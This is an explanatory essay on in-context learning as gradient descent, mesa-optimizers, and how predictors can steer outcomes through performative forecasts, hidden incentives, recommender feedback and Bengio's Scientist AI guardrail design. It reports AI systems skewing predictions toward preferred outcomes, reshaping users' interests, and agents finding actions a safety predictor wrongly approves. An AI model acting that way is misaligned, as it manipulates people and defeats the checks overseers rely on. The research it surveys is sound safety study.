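The formula also works when the inputs are lists of numbers. The dot then means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

An attention layer can compute this sum. At each position it produces a query, a key and a value. It scores every earlier position by taking the dot product of the current query with that position's key, then adds up the values, each weighted by its score. If the keys are the *x*ᵢ, the values are the *y*ᵢ and the query is *q*, the result is the sum above. The layer's output weights can supply the constant *η*/*N* if every prompt has the same number of examples.

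For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the average of *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is (2 + 8)/2 = 5, so one step with a learning rate of 0.4 gives a slope of 0.4 × 5 = 2, which fits both examples exactly. For *q* = 3, the attention scores are 3 and 6. Multiplying them by the values 2 and 4 gives 6 and 24, which average 15, and 0.4 × 15 = 6, the same prediction that a slope of 2 gives.

Most transformers also pass the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. With the same scores, the weights would be about 5% and 95%, and the layer would output 3.9. A weighted average of 2 and 4 cannot reach 6 without further processing, so the construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax.

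### Do trained networks match the construction?

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained linear attention layers on random regression problems and compared them with the construction. The trained layers matched the construction's error and predictions, even for inputs outside the training range. Averaging the trained and constructed weights produced a layer that worked about as well as either.

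Tests on unusual prompts help distinguish between methods that can give the same answers on ordinary ones. Least squares finds the slope that minimizes squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large slopes. It gives the best guess on average when slopes and noise both follow normal distributions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

| Examples in the prompt | Slope after one gradient step (rate 0.4) | Least squares | Ridge regression (penalty 1) |
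|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| (1, 2) and (3, 6) | 4 | 2 | 1.82 |

The first prompt can't be used to tell a gradient step from least squares. On the second prompt, the learning rate is too high and the gradient step overshoots, so a network that overshoots in the same way is probably taking a gradient step.

The researchers also measured how much each network's prediction changed when they slightly changed the input. The sensitivities of the trained and constructed layers had a cosine similarity of 1, so they pointed in the same direction. The forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* considers this the most important result, because two linear models with a similarity of 1 are the same up to a scaling factor. But it adds that the match is less surprising than it looks, because one gradient step on a linear model is a simple linear operation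 and a linear attention layer can do little else. *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* later proved that, for a single linear layer trained on random regression problems, the best possible weights carry out one gradient step, with the step size adjusted separately for different directions.

Larger networks match gradient descent less closely. Two-layer networks did better than two ordinary gradient steps, and the similarity stayed below 1. It reached 1 only when von Oswald and colleagues compared the networks with a variant they called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps. One objection in the post is that GD++ has an adjustable parameter. The post also raises the question of why GD++ appears in two-layer networks but not in single layers. This is probably because transformed inputs are useful only if another layer follows.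 The objection about softmax attention is harder to answer, because the similarity in those networks came close to 1 at best.

### From number pairs to sequences

Every training prompt for these networks was a regression problem, whereas language models only learn to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) therefore trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers, each with its own hidden rule. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, for instance, each number is twice the previous one. Pairing each number with the next gives the same examples as before, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a slope of 2 predicts that 8 will follow 4.

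To learn from such pairs, a network first has to bring neighbouring items together, and probes showed that early layers did this. After the first layer, the activations at one position also contained the previous item, or several earlier items when the researchers hid part of the system's state. Later layers could then improve a linear model of the sequence by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues called this mechanism a mesa-optimizer because training had produced it.

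The experiment removes the explicit regression task, but the network still has to learn in context to predict well, because every sequence has a new rule. In ordinary text, by contrast, a model can predict many passages from stored knowledge.

### Do large language models learn this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that constructing transformer weights that carry out gradient descent proves that such weights exist, but not that models trained on ordinary text learn from prompts in this way.

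They tested the second claim on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. They put up to eight examples of a task, such as sorting news stories by topic, in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent and tested it without them in the prompt. Prompting was usually more accurate. The two methods also produced different predictions: the ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning on 512 examples instead of eight raised accuracy by 26 to 33 percentage points on the four datasets, to a level comparable with prompting on far fewer examples.

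However, repeatedly adjusting a whole model to fit eight examples leads to overfitting, which a network might avoid by fitting a small model within its activations. Shen and colleagues tried to account for this by fine-tuning only the value weights of one layer. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning remained, but they could not test every part of the network that might hold such a model. The results are therefore good evidence that prompting is not equivalent to fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model inside the network.

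Their argument from order has a similar limit. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, because it adds up their contributions. LLaMA's answers changed when the researchers reordered the examples, and they changed more than the results of versions of gradient descent that can depend on order. This rules out an exact match, but an approximate form of gradient descent that gave extra weight to recent examples would also depend on order.

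They also found far fewer near-zero weights in LLaMA than the construction requires. This is weak evidence against LLaMA doing the same calculation, since a network could do it in rotated coordinates without so many zeros.

In a more recent comparison, *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) gave Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models the same examples by prompting and by fine-tuning, and also compared the models' activations. These were fairly similar in the first and last layers but differed in the middle ones, where the models were expected to process the examples as a set. The researchers then trained models to reproduce the activations caused by prompting, and afterwards fine-tuned them as usual. With four examples of a film-review task, the added step raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy from 65% to 90%, so ordinary fine-tuning had evidently not led the model to the same solution.

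The question about Germany suggests another explanation for in-context learning. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* points out that the model already stores the answer, and the examples only show which kind of answer to give. The model could work that out by recognizing the task, without fitting anything to the examples.

### Counting, recognizing and mirror descent

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found both learning and recognition in the same kind of network. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had its own transition probabilities.

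Some networks learned to count how often each state followed another. If B had followed A three times out of four earlier in the sequence, they gave B a probability of about 75% after the next A. Others learned to recognize which training chain had produced the sequence and retrieve its stored probabilities. Recognition works with less data but fails on new chains. The two methods used different circuits, and each also had a cruder version that ignored the order of the states.

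The networks' method depended on the number of training chains. With few chains, the networks memorized them. With more, they first learned to count and then gradually switched to memorizing. Above a second threshold, they seemed to keep counting indefinitely. This fits the argument that varied tasks favour general procedures over stored answers, but the general procedure here is counting, which doesn't require the network to compare candidates.

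Another task led to a different algorithm, mirror descent. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each token depends on one of several earlier positions. Each sequence has its own hidden weights for how often each position matters, and these weights must be positive and add up to one. Mirror descent is a relative of gradient descent that respects these conditions by multiplying the weights instead of adding to them.

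Suppose only the last two positions can matter, and the network starts by giving each a weight of 50%. For each of the next ten tokens, it divides credit between the two positions according to how well each explains the token. If the totals are 7 and 3, multiplying them by a step size of 0.25 gives new weights in the ratio e^1.75 to e^0.75, or about 73% to 27%. D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that a simplified three-layer transformer can carry out exactly one such step, with the softmax performing the final calculation. The networks they trained closely matched this construction in their attention patterns and predictions, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps.

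Small transformers can therefore learn different methods depending on the task and the variety of the training data. None of these experiments shows which method a large language model uses on ordinary text, and it may use more than one.

### Gradient descent as a description

Some claims that language models perform gradient descent depend only on rewriting the mathematics. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is the same as a small change to the block's weights. Suppose a weight of 3 multiplies an attention output that is 2 without the examples and 4 with them. The result with the examples is 12. Removing the examples and raising the weight to 6 also gives 12.

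Dherin and colleagues stress that the network never makes this change, which would be a different calculation with the same output. They also showed that one can describe the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledged that this is true of any sequence of additive changes, given a suitable loss. The equivalence holds even for an untrained network, so it cannot be evidence that training has produced an optimizer.

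The equivalent weight change also varies from token to token. If the examples raised another token's attention output from 1 to 4, the weight would have to become 12 instead of 6. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the designs of the Llama and Gemma models and notes that the changes must be recomputed at each step. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces a single set of weights that is used for every later input.

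The trained regression layers are better evidence because their loss has an independent meaning. Squared error measures how well a slope fits the examples, and the layers' computation matches a step that reduces this error.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Commenters on the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* disagreed about the 2022 result. The commenter davidad called it "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", but nostalgebraist replied that the label is "vacuous" unless the system can adapt to a different objective. Otherwise, one could choose a function that makes any program look like an optimizer. MEG has the same problem when the utility function can refer to a system's own actions.

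One could test this by adding a third example, (1, 8), to (1, 2) and (2, 4). The slope that minimizes squared error is then 3, but the slope that minimizes absolute error is still 2. A network would have a replaceable objective if researchers could switch its answer from 3 to 2 by editing a representation of its loss, and it then minimized absolute error on other prompts too. The linear attention construction has no such representation. Squared error is implicit in the formula the layer computes, so a different loss would need a different layer.

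A single layer makes one correction to one starting guess, so it is a poor fit for the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective. Deeper networks that improve an estimate from layer to layer fit it better. They do not compare complete alternatives, but neither does ordinary gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as the standard example of a base optimizer.

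What the loss measures matters more for safety. In the worked example, the loss depends only on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which were in the prompt before the network calculated anything. No output can change them, so the calculation does not favour outputs for their effects on the world. An error, such as overshooting to a slope of 4, results in a bad prediction. The maze agent that heads for red objects, by contrast, is dangerous because it skilfully brings about the wrong outcome. A single gradient step is only a weighted sum, so the regression results are also weak evidence about whether training would find a procedure that ranks actions by their consequences.

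Fitting can still contribute to steering if the network uses the fitted model to choose actions. For example, Wang and colleagues' recurrent network based its choices in the two-step task on what it had learned from earlier rewards. A prompt might also show someone's moves through several mazes, all ending at the same square. A network that fitted the moves well could continue them in a new maze and reach that square, even though its loss measured only how well it fitted the examples. An investigator could replace the examples with routes to a different square to find out where the target came from. If the network still headed for the old square, the target probably came from its weights.

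## Can a predictor come to steer what it predicts?

A network that continues someone's routes through a maze will head for the square that person was trying to reach. Language models can pick up goals in the same way on a much larger scale, because people wrote most of their training text and usually wanted something when they wrote it. A predictor could also come to favour certain outcomes without copying anyone. If its predictions affect the events it predicts, training may reward predictions that make those events easier to predict.

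### Goals copied from people

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer what the writer of a text believes, wants and intends, and that these inferences affect what the models write next. To illustrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a set B, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and lists ten statements that the author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without telling it who wrote them.

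The network did not express a consistent view across articles. Of those it generated, 31% fitted an author of type A, 33% fitted type B, and the rest fitted only the third type. Within an article, however, its internal state encoded the author's type, which a probe applied at the fifth token identified with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles by type A authors, it generated type A statements 89% of the time. The right internal state therefore made the network write like an agent with A's beliefs, although it wasn't one.

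*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by janus, distinguishes a model (the simulator) from the characters it produces (the simulacra). janus thought that a model trained only to predict text does not have its characters' goals, just as the laws of physics govern people but do not have their goals. Such a model can write a villain's clever plan and then the mistake that ruins it, because many stories go that way.

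A measure of goal-directedness applied to one conversation may therefore detect a character's goal. Suppose a model plays the seller in some negotiations and the buyer in others. If it pushes the price up as the seller and down as the buyer, the goals probably come from the roles. If the price ends up high in both cases, the model may have a tendency of its own, or it may be worse at playing buyers. Copied goals can still do harm, because a persuasive email has the same effect on its reader whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character.

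The question is harder for AI assistants, which developers train further after the model learns to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats the assistant as one character that this training selects and refines. The paper leaves open whether all of an assistant's goals belong to that character. At one extreme, the underlying model might have goals of its own and play the assistant only to serve them. At the other, it might be a neutral simulation engine. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch to whichever character holds their attention, even if no character has the goal of keeping them engaged.

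One experiment tested whether an assistant's preferences affect text outside its own replies. The prompt was a user's message that promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if tails, and the model had to continue the message with the result. In one example, heads led to a probability puzzle that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails led to a harmful request. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the version without the further training gave each result about a 50% probability.

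This is a very poor forecast of a fair coin. Log loss, which is minus the log of the probability given to what happened, would average 2.37 nats in that example, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. The prediction seems to have shifted towards an outcome and become less accurate as a result. The original predictor showed no such shift, so imitation alone did not cause it. Marks and colleagues did not think that observations like this were enough to show where the preference is located.

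### Forecasts that change events

A prediction is performative if making it affects the outcome. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecasts of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 50%, customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 1%. If it is 50% or higher, many customers withdraw their money and the chance is 80%. A forecast of either 1% or 80% would therefore be accurate once published.

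The expected log loss is 0.056 nats for the 1% forecast and 0.500 nats for the 80% forecast, because a run that almost never happens is easier to predict than one that happens four times in five. Training that rewards accuracy after publication therefore favours the 1% forecast, which makes a run unlikely. This result is fortunate, because the training rewards predictability rather than bank safety. If a low forecast made a run 20% likely and a high one made it 99% likely, the same training would favour the high forecast and so cause runs.

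Whether this pressure exists depends on how developers train the system.

| Training method | Effect in the original example |
|---|---|
| Fit a fixed record of past events | No pressure towards either forecast |
| Publish a forecast, fit the results, and repeat | Settles at 1% or 80%, depending on the first forecast |
| Publish forecasts from several versions and keep the version with the lowest loss | Favours 1% |

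Language models learn to predict text from a fixed record. As janus pointed out, nobody samples the model's output during this training and evaluates its consequences, so training does not reward the model for making future text more predictable. If the record describes forecasts that caused bank runs, the model can learn that forecasts have such effects, but using that knowledge to cause or prevent a run would not reduce its training error.

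Under the second method in the table, if the system starts with a forecast of 30%, runs occur 1% of the time and the forecast moves to 1%, while if it starts at 60%, runs occur 80% of the time and the forecast moves to 80%. Each update treats the observed results as given, so the system never compares the two stable forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, under suitable conditions, repeated training of this kind leads to accurate forecasts without selecting among them by score.

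Rewarding a system for accuracy measured after publication can produce inaccurate forecasts. Suppose 60% is the only forecast that matches the resulting chance of a run, and each 10 points added to the published figure raise that chance by 5 points. A forecast of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance of a run to 80% and has an expected squared error of 0.20. The system scores better by exaggerating because the higher forecast makes the outcome more predictable.

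Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is generally inaccurate. In their simulations of simple artificial cases, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. No rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even with two outcomes, the rule would still favour some accurate forecasts over others.

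### Tests for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether learning systems exploit their influence on their own future data. It calls an incentive hidden if a system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the score that the system is meant to improve stays the same.

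In the first test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the most accurate prediction for each. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number has no random variation on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error on the next step, so it lowers the total error if that variance is greater than 0.25.

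The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but always defecting earns −0.5 per round, while always cooperating earns 0. The researchers trained the system to consider only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation would show that it had learned to give up current reward to improve its own future conditions.

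Learners given ordinary training passed both tests. Population-based training runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. When it was added with large populations, the learners often failed both tests. Each learner was still training on its immediate score, but the replacement step favoured those whose earlier behaviour had made their current task easier. This selection pressure is the same kind as in choosing the best of several outputs, but it acts on whole learners and accumulates over many rounds.

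Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also cooperated in the game about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it considered only the current reward and had no replacement step. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly experiences two of the four cases in the table: defecting after defecting (reward −0.5) and cooperating after cooperating (reward 0). It can then estimate cooperation to be as good as defection. So designing a system to consider only the current reward does not guarantee that it will act as if it ignores the future.

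Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners among separate copies of the environment. If a learner improves future conditions in one copy, another learner gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population.

### Recommenders that change their users

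A recommender system predicts what people will click on and chooses what to show them. It can become more accurate by learning their interests, by making those interests more predictable, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. A developer who checks only its accuracy cannot tell which of these caused an improvement.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service to study the problem. Showing a user an article increased that user's interest in its topic, and users whose interests matched the top article became more likely to return. They ran the simulation 20 times with ordinary training and 20 times with population-based training.

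Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps the service usually had only one type of user left. At equal accuracy, recommenders from population-based training caused more change than ordinary ones when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Context swapping did not work well here.

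The simulation's rules guarantee that any recommender will change its users' interests, so a change alone is not evidence that the recommender was exploiting that effect. The extra change produced by one group of recommenders, at equal accuracy, is better evidence because the two groups differed only in how they were trained. It does not measure how large the effect is among real people, whose interests also change for many other reasons. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which seeing a false news story made people more likely to believe it. This supports one of the simulation's assumptions, but not the size of the effect it assumes.

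### A predictor designed to have no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed building AI systems that explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. The proposed "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an AI agent's next action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

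*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed version that addresses both copied goals and feedback. To prevent copied goals, it proposes relabeling the training text. If someone writes "this drug is safe", the relabeled text would say that this person made the claim, and the predictor would separately estimate whether the drug is safe. When asked about the drug, the predictor should then estimate the facts rather than imitate what a person would say.

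To guard against feedback, they require training to be consequence-invariant, which means it never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of releasing its predictions. Developers must not choose between two versions by comparing their accuracy after release, because in the bank example that would favour the 1% forecast. Observations made after release can be used only as data for a later training run. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan across many answers.

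A hidden optimizer might still arise by accident. To limit this risk, Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly rating dangerous actions as safe. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

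These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. The argument that *R* is tiny depends on how many errors must occur together. If a disaster needed 20 wrong safety ratings, and each had an independent 1% chance, the probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But a single internal flaw could cause all 20, in which case the errors would not be independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a flaw must still produce a rare pattern of answers, and that training does not directly select for that pattern. This is plausible for an elaborate plan. It is less reassuring if a procedure that improves prediction also tends to produce the dangerous pattern, because *C* could then be large.

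Penalizing training error may also do little to prevent steering. Rating a harm as 1% likely when the right figure is 50% adds about 1.6 nats to the expected error on that question. If this happens on one question in a million, it adds only 0.0000016 nats to the average error, which ordinary imperfections in training could easily hide.

### Objections and later changes

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that a predictor without goals could still give dangerous advice. For example, if someone asks how to cure cancer, it might answer with a plan that includes building an AI agent. The post also objects that training on human text might bring back the characters that the design is meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues intend relabelling to prevent this, but they specify what it must achieve and do not provide a finished method. A predictor of what people say would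 still need to represent their goals, and the design works only if those representations do not control its answers about facts.

The post also argues that a system cannot learn what causes what without acting on the world or making assumptions about causes. This does limit what a system can learn from passive data, but that data can include experiments other people have carried out. A commenter added that an AI system could start from useful assumptions, such as that causes usually come before effects. Neither reply shows that a passive system would match one that can choose its own experiments.

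A commenter on the forum post *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* raises another objection, that errors in a predictor's world model could act like persistent goals. If a predictor consistently overestimated the risks of one treatment and hospitals followed its advice, it would reliably push patients towards the alternatives, even though it had no preference among the treatments and compared no plans. This would be implicit optimization in the broad sense, and excluding hidden agents would not prevent it.

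The 2025 proposal was to make predictions as if the AI system did not exist or could not affect the world. This removes the incentive to choose a self-fulfilling forecast, but can make the forecast wrong once people read it. In the 2026 version, the system instead predicts what would happen if a particular forecast were released. In the bank example, it would report a 1% chance of a run after a 1% forecast and an 80% chance after an 80% forecast. Separate software, which people can inspect, would then select the forecast to publish.

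That software still needs a rule for choosing. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a deterministic rule that treats outcomes symmetrically, so the choice doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A bank regulator might reasonably prefer a rule that avoids bank runs. Writing that preference into the software would make the optimization explicit and open to challenge.

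Bengio has also moved towards building agents. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, he said that one could use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely, and choose actions on that basis. He expects similar safety guarantees to hold. However, an agent that searches through many actions tends to find the ones whose risks the predictor underestimates. If the predictor wrongly approves 1% of harmful actions, independently of one another, an agent that proposes 100 harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the predictor's own checks with partly independent ones, which would help if they do not miss the same harmful actions.

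Training a leading model from scratch in this way would cost billions, but Bengio's organization, LawZero, had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview. According to Wiblin, critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice and worry that it would arrive too late to matter.

### Opening and cutting the feedback path

An investigator can test for steering through feedback by training matched systems with the feedback path open and with it cut. In Krueger and colleagues' prediction test, when the path is open, a prediction above 0.5 for one number makes the other number vary less. When the path is cut, the prediction has no effect on that variation. If false predictions develop only in the open version, the feedback probably caused them.

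If the investigator cuts the path only after training, a system with fixed weights might go on predicting 0.6 out of habit, just as an overtrained mouse goes on pressing a lever. Feedback could still have shaped that habit during training. The investigator should therefore also resume training with the path cut and see whether the predictions return to zero.

A forecaster can change its behaviour without steering. An honest forecaster that knows whether the newspaper will publish its forecast should give different answers in the two cases, because publication changes the chance of a run. A more informative test is to ask systems from both training conditions the same conditional question, such as how likely a run would be if the newspaper published a forecast of 80%. The right answer is 80% for both, so a consistent difference between their answers would need another explanation.

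For a recommender, the investigator could randomly assign users to two versions, one that developers selected using its effects on later clicks and one selected without that information. A third group, who see articles in random order, would show how much users' interests change without either version. If the two versions predict clicks equally well but the one selected using later clicks changes its users more, it has probably gained some of its accuracy by changing them. By contrast, a model that learned to write like a persuader from human text should influence readers equally strongly whether or not developers selected it using its later effects, and the direction of that influence should change when the investigator gives it a different character to play.
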